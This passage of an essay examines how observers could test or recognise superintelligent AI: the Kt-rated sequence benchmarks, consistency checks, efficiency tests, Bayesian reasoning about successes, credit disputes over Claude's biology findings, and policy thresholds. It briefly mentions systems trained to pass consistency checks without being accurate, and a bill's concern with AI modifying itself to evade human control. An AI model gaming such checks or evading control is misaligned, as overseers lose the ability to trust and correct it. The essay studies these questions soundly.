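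The success rate of OpenAI's October batch can be estimated because the number of attempts is known. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results, a rate of about 9 per cent, which Leech and colleagues contrast with 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. The true rate could be lower, because some of the results are partial or may be wrong. It could also be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to release the problems that its model failed to solve as well. FrontierMath Erdős is better on these points because its problems, budget and failures are all public, but it is a much smaller test.

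### Problems built backwards from their answers

Nobody can rate the difficulty of an unsolved problem in advance, so Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* starts from the solution. The examiner chooses a rule, uses it to produce a sequence, and asks the candidate to continue the sequence. The examiner therefore knows the answer, even if nobody could have worked out the rule from the sequence.

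To rate each item's difficulty, Hernández-Orallo uses a measure that Leonid Levin introduced in 1973:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), over all programs p that produce x

Here ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes to run. The formula reflects how long it takes to find p by search. Someone who knows nothing about a sequence can try programs systematically, giving shorter ones more time. This search finds p within about 2^ℓ(p) × τ(p) steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p). Each extra bit of Kt therefore doubles the search time, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand.

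The original version of the test, from 1998, used programs for a minimal computer with no knowledge of the world. The new version uses a language model as the computer, so a program can be an English phrase such as "the weekdays backwards". The length of the phrase depends on the probability the model assigns to each part, so a word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits. Running time is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model writes while it works out the continuation.

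A well-known flaw of sequence puzzles is that more than one rule may fit. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but d if the rule is one a and then two of every other letter. The two rules are about equally simple, so the puzzle has no fair answer. Hernández-Orallo accepts a puzzle only if no rival rule of similar complexity fits the visible terms but continues them differently. Two rules count as similar if their complexity differs by less than the simplest exception clause would add. Without that limit, someone could always make a rival by adding "except for the next term" to the true rule.

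In an item based on one of the paper's examples, with invented bit counts, the rule is to write the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, in order. Hydrogen, helium, lithium, beryllium, boron and carbon give H, H, L, B, B, C. If the rule takes 30 bits and the smallest exception clause takes 10, any rival has to take more than 40. One rival repeats the visible letters forever, which takes 6 bits for the instruction and 4 for each letter.

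| Visible letters | Cost of repeating them | Does the rival survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (up to C) | 30 bits | Yes |
| 8 (up to O) | 38 bits | Yes |
| 9 (up to F) | 42 bits | No |

A candidate shown six letters could make a good case for H, but with nine letters the element rule is clearly simpler. If no other rival rule remains, the item becomes H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, and the candidate has to supply the next five letters, which are N, N, M, A, S, for neon, sodium (Na), magnesium, aluminium and silicon.

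The item also needs a certificate that the answer can be reached from the visible letters. To provide it, a small reference model is given the nine letters and a hint, such as "chemical elements", and must continue the sequence correctly. Suppose the hint takes 12 bits to specify, which is less than the full rule takes because the visible letters already make the hint more likely. Suppose also that the model writes 512 tokens, which adds 9 bits. The item's difficulty is then 21 bits, equivalent to a search of about two million steps. If the model could continue the sequence without a hint, only the 9 bits for time would count.

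The reference model only has to follow a hint, while the system under test has to find the rule unaided. The first task is easier, just as multiplying numbers is easier than factoring their product, so a weak model can certify questions that a much stronger one fails to answer.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, generated 151 items, 107 of which gave consistent sequences when it ran the rules repeatedly. The main reference model, Qwen3-14B, has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. By its scores, 71 items had no close rival, and it certified 51 of them.

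Hernández-Orallo then gave the 51 items to twelve language models. They solved items with a higher Kt less often, with a rank correlation of −0.79 (−1 would mean that success always fell as Kt rose). GPT-5.6 Sol did best. According to a curve fitted to its results, it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time on items of up to 129 bits and less than one-third of the time on items between 190 and 380 bits, the range that includes the hardest item. A considerably better system could therefore still score higher on the test. The models' scores also correlated fairly well (0.76) with their positions on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

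The ratings predict difficulty (a correlation of −0.79), but this gives less support to the theory behind them, because ratings that leave out running time do almost as well (−0.78). A much cruder measure, which ignores the rule and uses only how improbable the visible terms are under Qwen3-14B, reaches −0.68.

The range above GPT-5.6 Sol also depends heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | Items with no close rival | Certified items | Range where GPT-5.6 Sol mostly fails |
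|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | 190 to 380 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | 178 to 187 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | None |

The smaller Qwen model also gave many items a higher difficulty than the larger one did, because it couldn't follow the shorter hints. This is a milder form of the reference machine problem. Hernández-Orallo thinks a language model is at least a meaningful choice, since it contains much of what people know.

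The bits can't literally measure how much work a candidate does. A blind search at 129 bits would take about 7 × 10³⁸ steps, far more than any computer could run, yet GPT-5.6 Sol usually solves such items. It presumably has knowledge that makes the right rule much more likely than Qwen3-14B's estimate. Each rating is also only an upper limit, because there may be an undiscovered hint that takes fewer bits. An item rated at 380 bits might have a short solution that neither Gemini nor Qwen found, and a stronger system might find it immediately.

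A similar doubt applies to the rule against rivals, because it depends on Gemini finding them. If a stronger system found a simpler rule that Gemini had missed, the test would mark its answer wrong, as a faulty answer key would. More searching would make this rarer, but a weaker examiner can't be sure it never happens.

Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that his items are all sequences, in English and mostly about Western culture, and that they are sparse above the best model's level. He suggests small games as a next step. He did not test people, so his scale, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, has no marked human level.

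SuperARC, a rival test that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, also asks for the patterns behind sequences of increasing complexity. Hernández-Orallo criticises it for using a fixed list of mostly binary sequences and for allowing more than one continuation. SuperARC's designers treat cultural knowledge as contamination, and strings of 0s and 1s largely remove it, so a system gains little from having read more than another. The test's main finding is that language models, when asked for the pattern behind a sequence, mostly give the equivalent of "print the sequence". Hernández-Orallo thinks this is unsurprising because the binary strings make the test too narrow. For a short string without regularities, printing the sequence may well be the best answer available. Hernández-Orallo has a competing test to defend, but a rule against rival continuations does seem necessary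 if a wrong continuation is to count as a mistake.

### Contradictions

When a question has no answer key and nobody can build one, an examiner can still ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and tried it in three fields.

Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on pairs of equivalent positions. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, for example, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to who is winning. Leela sometimes gave very different evaluations to positions that were equivalent in this way. In forecasting, GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get worse in some later years, although a record can only stand or improve. In law, an AI judge granted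 a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

None of these checks required the examiners to know the right evaluation, forecast or verdict. The checks can also put a lower limit on the error. Suppose a chess program gives White a 70 per cent expected score in one position and 40 per cent in its mirror image. The true value must be the same in both, so the two errors add up to at least 30 points. At least one error is therefore 15 points or more, though the check doesn't show which evaluation is worse.

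In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured how much a trader could earn without risk by betting against a system whose forecasts contradict each other. If a system gives each of two finalists a 60 per cent chance of winning, the trader can sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents. Each ticket pays a dollar if that finalist wins, so the trader collects $1.20, pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents whoever wins. The researchers also checked the forecasts against the actual outcomes and found that more consistent systems tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore a useful early indicator of accuracy on questions that will take years to resolve.

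But the correlation comes from particular systems and may not hold for others, especially if developers start training systems to pass the checks. Passing every check proves very little about skill. A chess program that rated every position as level would be useless but would never contradict itself, and a forecaster could assign perfectly coherent probabilities on the basis of astrology. A contradiction does prove that there is an error somewhere, but Leela's contradictions did not stop it from beating every human player.

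### Questions nobody can check

When answers can't be checked mechanically, examiners usually turn to expert judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a careful example, the First Proof project, whose organisers collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty referees marked 39 written answers from four AI systems without knowing whose they were, and seven of the problems received at least one passing answer. The referees could also assess novelty and clarity, which Lean does not check. But mathematicians had already solved all the problems, and the referees had to be able to follow the answers, so the method becomes less reliable as systems surpass their examiners.

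It is harder still to judge whether a system produces good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures only the ability to solve problems, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model generated some of the problems in the October batch itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Lean can confirm the answers to such problems, but it may take years of further work to learn whether they were worth posing, if we learn at all.

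Long-range strategy is similarly hard to test. Suppose a government asks a system how to avoid war with a neighbour for the next fifty years. The system may recommend a concession that experienced diplomats consider foolish. If the government makes the concession and peace lasts, nobody can rerun the fifty years without it to see whether it mattered. Examiners could test the system's short-term predictions, such as how the neighbour will respond next year. They could also swap the countries' names and see whether the advice changes. But a system could pass both tests and still give bad advice, because a strategy may work well for ten years and fail in the fortieth.

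Moral judgements may be impossible to check, even after a delay. An examiner can catch inconsistency, such as a system condemning a lie by one politician and excusing the same lie by another. But two people can each be consistent and still disagree about whether it is right to kill one innocent person to save five others, and no experiment will show which of them is mistaken. If a system reached a moral conclusion that nearly everyone rejected, people could check its facts and reasoning for errors. If they found none, they would still not know whether the system had understood something they had missed or had started from the wrong values.

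## What would show an observer that a system is superintelligent

Superintelligence covers nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody will ever test most of them, so an observer has to infer general ability from a limited number of results. A checked proof, for example, shows only that a system can prove one theorem. People often infer ability from results, as when a patient who knows no medicine judges which of two surgeons is better by their patients' survival rates. With a superintelligence, though, the observer may be unable to predict its actions, follow its reasons or, in some cases, judge the outcomes.

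### Surprise and success

A beginner can't predict the moves of a chess grandmaster or of someone who picks moves at random. With twenty legal moves, the beginner might give each a 5 per cent chance, whoever is playing. But the beginner expects to lose to the grandmaster and has a decent chance against the random player.

A machine could instead pick its moves at random, using the probabilities the beginner would assign to the grandmaster's moves. The beginner would then have the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but would expect to lose to the grandmaster and beat the machine. So the beginner's confidence that the grandmaster will win must come from believing that the grandmaster compares the options and picks the one most likely to win, not from beliefs about particular moves. This is Vingean uncertainty, and it exists only because the beginner can't calculate where each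 move leads.

The beginner should therefore interpret a strange move according to who plays it. An apparent blunder by the random player should make the beginner more confident, but one by the grandmaster should make the beginner suspect that the move is better than it looks, because the grandmaster chose not to play the obvious move.

The best-known example comes from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely have played at that stage. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a human making that move at about 1 in 10,000. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and professionals came to admire the move. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis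 and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider pattern, in which AlphaGo learned to play moves that were improbable for professionals and still beat the best of them.

A surprising move is, on its own, weak evidence of superior skill. In the fourth game, Lee also played a move that AlphaGo had rated at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo then made several odd moves that were bad, and lost. An observer who had learned from move 37, two games earlier, to trust all of AlphaGo's strange moves would have been wrong about these.

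Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, similarly argues that programs less capable than people overall can be just as hard to predict if they search for solutions where people don't look. He also describes the opposite case, in which a solution is excellent but the observer can't see why. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would lack the physics to see why it works. If somebody switched one on, though, they would notice the room getting cold.

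An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can still find some evidence of its intelligence. For example, a person who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity with little loss and knew how to do it, even without knowing what the electricity was for.

### Looking for mistakes

Another approach is to ask whether the observer can catch the system making a mistake. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines two properties that a system can have relative to a particular observer:

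- A system is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict the direction of its errors.
- It is instrumentally efficient if its plan achieves its own goals at least as well as the best plan the observer can think of.

An efficient system can still be far off, for example in estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But if a person could predict that the estimate would be 10 per cent too low, the system could use the same reasoning to correct it. Similarly, share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether a large company's price will rise or fall over the next month.

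This suggests a test in which critics write down, before the result is known, a direction in which the system will err or a better plan for its goals. Suppose a system estimates the costs of 100 bridges, aiming to be too high as often as too low, and a critic predicts that most of the estimates will be too low. If the system has no such bias and its errors are independent, the chance that 65 or more will be too low is less than one in 500. But if a thousand critics each predicted a different bias, one or two would probably do that well by luck, so a successful critic should have to repeat the result on new bridges.

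Plans are harder to test because people usually carry out only one of them. Chess is an exception, since anyone can return to the same position and play on from each of the competing moves. The system's goal also has to be fixed before the test. Otherwise an observer could decide after every apparent mistake that the system wanted something else, and no behaviour could fail.

Whether an observer can spot a system's mistakes depends on the observer. An ordinary player will never find a better move than a modern chess program, but according to Arbital, a grandmaster with hours to think might. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient relative to every human and every group of humans, meaning that none of them could foresee its mistakes. KataGo beats professionals at Go but would fail that test, because a person who knows that it misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones can foresee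 its mistake. So failing the test does not show that a system is below human level.

Passing the efficiency test shows that the observer can't improve on the system, but not that the system is much better than the observer. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is efficient relative to everyone, and so is a forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads. To conclude that a system is much better, the observer also needs evidence that the task leaves room to do much better than the observer does.

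Arbital uses the idea of efficiency to argue that companies aren't superintelligences. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because investors had seen for years that he was a mistake. One commenter replies that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency, since a system could be dangerous or immensely valuable even if people could spot some of its errors. That seems right, but efficiency is useful as evidence because sceptics can test a claim of it by looking for such errors.

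### Ten surprising successes

Bayes' rule shows how quickly a record of success should change an observer's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose an observer starts out 1 per cent confident that a system far exceeds people in some field. The system gives advice that experts find surprising. Such advice works 90 per cent of the time if the system does far exceed people, and 30 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each success multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. After four successes in a row, the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45 per cent. After ten, they are 59,049 to 99, or about 99.8 per cent.

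A failure divides the odds by 7, so nine successes and one failure would give a probability of about 97 per cent. The advice has to be surprising, because advice that any expert would have given works about as often under either hypothesis, so its success barely changes the odds.

This calculation assumes that the ten trials are independent, that the observer can tell success from failure, and that there are only two possibilities to consider. Relaxing any one of these assumptions makes a large difference:

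| Assumption | Probability that the system far exceeds people, after ten apparent successes |
|---|---|
| All the original assumptions hold | 99.8% |
| There is a 5% chance that a shared cause makes all ten succeed | 7% |
| The observer mistakes half of all failures for successes | 31% |
| There is also a 10% prior chance that the system is only slightly better than people, with an 80% success rate | 25% |

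A shared cause might be a rising market, which makes ten bold share tips all pay off. The last row shows the most troubling problem for recognising superintelligence. Ten successes practically rule out an ordinary system, but they hardly separate slight superiority from vast superiority, because success rates of 80 and 90 per cent are so close. Winning a hundred games of chess in a row has the same weakness, since it shows the winner's minimum lead but not how much larger the lead could be. The remedy is to choose tasks so hard that a slightly superhuman system would usually fail.

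The observer's ability to score outcomes also matters for politics. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people must be able to judge the authority's record independently, though they needn't understand its reasoning. Rost argues that a radical gap in ability threatens this condition. People can sometimes judge the record despite a gap, as when a patient checks how many of a surgeon's patients survived. The threat is greatest where the system's own explanations shape what people count as a success.

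### What a passed test certifies

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a preprint from October, proves that no test lets a weak observer fully measure one component of a stronger system's ability: discrimination, which here means telling inputs apart.

In Mahran's worked example, a judge marks solutions to problems. Each solution ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed, which makes twenty possible solutions. The judge reads only the final digit, so the judge can tell only ten groups apart. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends the examinee a solution, and the examinee passes by returning any solution that looks the same to the judge.

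An examinee that reads both the reasoning and the digit can pass by always returning a valid solution with the right digit. An examinee that reads only the digit can return exactly the same replies, so the judge can't tell them apart. But an examinee that reads only the digit and mistakes every 8 for a 3 will fail at least once, because it has to give the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and to one ending in 8, and that reply can't be right for both.

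The general proof has the same structure. An examinee that can tell apart everything the judge can, and perhaps more, can ignore any extra distinctions, work out which of the judge's groups each input belongs to, and reply accordingly. An examinee that misses one of the judge's distinctions must give the same reply to inputs that the judge requires it to answer differently. So passing shows that the examinee discriminates at least as finely as the judge, but not how much more finely. Mahran also proves that no other test this judge can grade would show more.

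The theorem relies on some strong assumptions:

- The examinee's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier ones.
- Perception is all or nothing, so two inputs either look identical or look different.
- The judge tries every input, which is never feasible in practice, and every input has an acceptable reply.

Random guessing weakens the minimum a little, because an examinee that can't tell two inputs apart might still pass on both by luck. The probability of this is at most one quarter, and it falls to at most 4^(−m) if the judge tries each input m times.

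This is consistent with the earlier case of an examiner who can confirm the factors of a huge number but can't find them, because Mahran's model leaves out how hard it is to work out a reply. The examiner can tell any two 600-digit numbers apart by reading the digits, but has no way to factor them. Mahran stresses that discrimination is necessary but not sufficient for competence. A program that only copies its input, for example, passes the echo test without understanding anything.

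It is much harder to verify that a system lacks an ability than that it has one, because a system that scores low might not have shown all it can do.

Harder questions don't solve this if the same judge marks the answers, but adding a different kind of judge can help. In Mahran's example, a second judge who reads only the reasoning can separate the twenty solutions into just two groups, but the two judges together can tell all twenty apart. This is a reason to choose examiners with different training over several who would notice the same things.

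### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, look at a system's whole stream of outputs instead of its score on a test. They call a system open-ended, relative to an observer, if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E be the average over chance. The two conditions are:

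- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later output T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Some future output is always harder to predict.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more outputs always makes a given later one easier to predict.

Novelty and learnability each exclude something that the other allows. A television showing pure static is learnable, because a viewer can gradually learn how often each shade appears, but after that it shows nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary channels, the pictures stay new, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

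Hughes and colleagues illustrate the observer's role with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could never learn the principles. An aerospace engineering student would find the designs new and instructive, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien would understand the designs perfectly and find nothing new in them.

AlphaGo in training counts as open-ended for a human Go player because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones, even though studying them improved those people's results against it. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, was open-ended for only about a month of training, after which the novelty of its behaviour levelled off. How long a system stays open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone reading progressively harder Wikipedia articles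 learns from each one until they start to forget the earlier ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, will struggle with the chain rule.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, but open-endedness is a poor sign that a system has become superintelligent. Wikipedia is open-ended for a while to someone reading through it, yet nobody would call a list of articles superintelligent. A system far enough beyond us would also stop being open-ended for us, because the definition requires that we learn from its outputs as well as being surprised by them, and we would no longer be learning. The definition works best for identifying systems that are ahead of an observer but that the observer can still learn from. How far ahead such a system can be depends on whether people can be taught superhuman ideas at all.

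### Who or what deserves the credit

Even a genuine success is weak evidence about a system if somebody else did the difficult part. A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to establish who did it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In viruses that infect bacteria, Claude had found a row of short repeated DNA sequences beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 software agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and picked out 20 candidates, work the company said would take an expert weeks or even months. People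 did all the laboratory work.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that he had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude while using it for his research. He worried that the drafts had helped train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

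The reporters reviewed messages and figures that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. This supports his claim that he was first, but not the suspicion that his drafts guided Anthropic's agents. Mestre found it striking that both groups had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment, but those data were a natural choice for anyone studying these viruses, and he said that coincidences happen. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the exact prompts and a record of what the agents did.

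On either account, the finding is poor evidence of superintelligence. Anthropic's own estimate implies that a human expert could have done the search, and Mestre's group had apparently made the same discovery. The 950 agents ran for nearly 20,000 hours in total, so the search shows at most an advantage in speed and numbers. The discovery may also be minor. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls the results very interesting but preliminary, and points out that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

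The dispute affects how observers should count successes. In the Bayesian example, surprising advice from an ordinary system worked 30 per cent of the time. If the system had already seen the answer, that figure might rise to 90 per cent, and a success would then be no evidence of superintelligence.

A second project raised the same difficulty in November. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for bacterial and viral relatives of vaults, hollow particles of unknown function found in animal and plant cells. They put 44 candidate genes into bacteria, and seven produced vault-like particles. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, finds it hard to say how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources.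 Mestre complained again, this time because he had been using Claude to develop software that models how such proteins assemble. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analysis, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026).

A controlled comparison could answer Rome's question. Researchers could give the same laboratory, budget and database to teams using the newest model, an older model or no model, and set them all problems whose answers exist only in unpublished notebooks that no model has seen. This would be expensive, but the companies making the claims could probably afford it easily.

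### Thresholds in public texts

Some public documents treat superintelligence as a threshold that governments or companies should watch for. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, has more than 133,000 signatories by Rost's count. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories want a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A ban on development has to apply before the system exists, so somebody would have to predict the system's abilities from existing systems rather than test it once it is finished.

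The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower bar. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. The AI must also be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly evade human control. The definition doesn't specify which humans the AI must match or require it to exceed them, so a system that Genewein and colleagues would call AGI might qualify. People could test for human-level performance fairly well, because they can still mark the work of a system about as capable as they are. The condition about evading control is much harder to test. The bill determines which developers it covers by the computing used in training,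 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which an engineer can count without judging the system's intelligence.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could confirm that a company has all three without deciding whether any of its systems is superintelligent.

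A rule that lets a company continue as long as its system stays below some level of ability requires evidence of the most the system can do, which tests are bad at providing. It would be easier to enforce a rule that takes effect once a system has shown some minimum ability, such as by producing machine-checked solutions to several problems on which specialists had spent years. But that rule would miss any system whose greatest strengths were in work nobody had thought to test.

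## Whether there are thoughts no human could follow

People can keep learning from a system that is ahead of them only if they can understand its ideas. If a superintelligence's only advantages were speed, memory and numbers, it would differ from us in degree, and a person with enough time and paper could eventually follow anything it thought. But Bostrom's quality superintelligence, a mind that thinks better than ours, might differ in kind, meaning that it could have ideas no person could ever understand, even with unlimited time and notes.

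### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind can differ from ours in kind. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that has an explanation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory.
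2. The human brain is a universal computer, so only its speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
3. People can extend their speed and memory with paper, with computers and perhaps one day with implants.
4. Understanding an explanation is a matter of having the right program, and people can acquire any such program.
5. So no other mind could understand anything that people could not.

In a conversation with the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch says that visiting aliens might have faster computers with more memory, but that ours could compute anything theirs could. He says this would be wrong if quantum theory were wrong.

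The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some concepts need special brain hardware that people lack. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch replies that any part of a brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job. If someone were born without the hardware for love, he argues, such a device could take its place.

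Deutsch argues in his book that if we could not understand some parts of the world however much we extended our brains, the world would not be explicable, and that believing this amounts to believing in the supernatural.

### From running a program to understanding it

The claims about computers and brains are fairly secure, at least if known physics is right, but the step from computing something to understanding it is the argument's weak point.

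With enough paper, a person could carry out any program by hand, including a large language model. Suppose the model needs a trillion arithmetic operations to write one word. At one operation a second, the person would need about 32,000 years for each word, and would then know the word but not why the model produced it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Perhaps the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, but the man does not. So being able to run any program by hand doesn't show that people can understand everything the program understands.

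Deutsch thinks people can take in the program itself, as they do when they learn a language, and not just follow its rules. But he also tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, after intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes have universal hardware too, and yet no ape understands physics. An ape with a human mind installed would be a person in an ape's body, and the original ape would have learned nothing. A human whose brain had been rewired to follow a superintelligence might be in the same position. Deutsch's conclusion is therefore most interesting as a claim about what people can learn by ordinary study, with their brains as they are, and universal hardware does little to support that claim.

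Patel tests that claim by looking at differences between people. He says 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in a national literacy survey could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answers that a limit affecting so many people can't be in their hardware. He blames culture and motivation, and recalls relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel objects that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests an inherited cause. Deutsch suggests that parents may unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share.

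That reply is strained because it relies on a trait nobody has identified. But IQ tests measure what people can do in an hour or two, and a slow learner may eventually learn the same things. Neither side has any evidence about what a person could learn in a thousand years.

The charge of supernaturalism is weaker still. A chimpanzee presumably can't understand why thunder follows lightning, but thunder is not supernatural. A fact can have an explanation that some minds can't grasp, so Deutsch needs a separate reason to think human minds can grasp every explanation. In the book, he only tentatively assumes that the abilities that make someone a person all arrive in a single jump.

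### Cognitive closure and the chimpanzee

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its usual name, cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. McGinn argued that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, but that the explanation is entirely natural and might be easy for another kind of mind.

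The linguist Noam Chomsky gives a simpler example. A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but apparently not through one where it has to turn at every junction with a prime number. More practice doesn't help, because the rat has no concept of a prime and no way to notice that it lacks one. We would likewise find it very hard to confirm that we are closed to a problem, because it would look just like one that is merely difficult. Philosophers still disagree about consciousness, as McGinn would expect, but a long failure to solve a problem doesn't show that it is beyond us, since Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove.

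Chimpanzees are the best evidence that some minds cannot grasp certain thoughts. Nobody thinks a chimpanzee would arrive at Newton's laws, even given a million years, and lessons wouldn't help much. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between chimpanzees and humans "clear and qualitative", and draw on it to suggest that a similar gap could exist between humans and a superintelligence.

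One reply is that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and that there is no further threshold to cross. Tally marks become useless for large numbers, but the ten digits can express any whole number, so no later notation can express one that they can't. Language may have done the same for ideas, because it lets people combine concepts without limit and lets each generation keep what the last one discovered. Like a chimpanzee, a human who grew up alone would not discover physics, and people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone did.

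This reply has two problems. First, chimpanzees that scientists raised among people and taught signs learned many symbols but no physics, so the learner's brain matters as well as culture. Second, the comparison with digits also supports the view that a language can have gaps its speakers don't notice. Ten digits can express every whole number but not the square root of two. Mathematicians had to invent a symbol for it, which they could do because they already had the idea. People who lacked an idea altogether would not notice that they had no word for it, and would probably think their language could express everything.

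The reply does show that the gap between a superintelligence and us would differ from the gap between us and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can't ask a physicist to explain something again more slowly, write down the answer or test it. People could do all three with a superintelligence, so they would probably get much further with its ideas than chimpanzees get with ours. But they might not understand all of them. An ape that could compare itself with monkeys and insects ten million years ago might also have concluded, wrongly, that it had crossed the last important threshold.

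### Finding, understanding, checking and using

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about understanding, which is only one of four relations that a person can have to an idea:

- **Finding** it means coming up with it.
- **Understanding** it means knowing why it works and what would happen if some part of it were different.
- **Checking** it means establishing that it is true or that it works.
- **Using** it means getting some benefit from it.

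A physics student can understand relativity without having discovered it. A child can understand Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody has been able to check whether it is true. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years, and could see that it worked, before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. A chimpanzee in a heated enclosure benefits from the thermostat without having invented it, understanding it or being able to check that it works.

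Suppose a superintelligence produces a proof that would take a person ten thousand years to read. At one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person reads 120,000 lines a year, so the proof would have 1.2 billion lines. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that form the sides of a right-angled triangle). The computer-generated proof was about 200 terabytes, and the same reader would need far longer than ten thousand years to read it.

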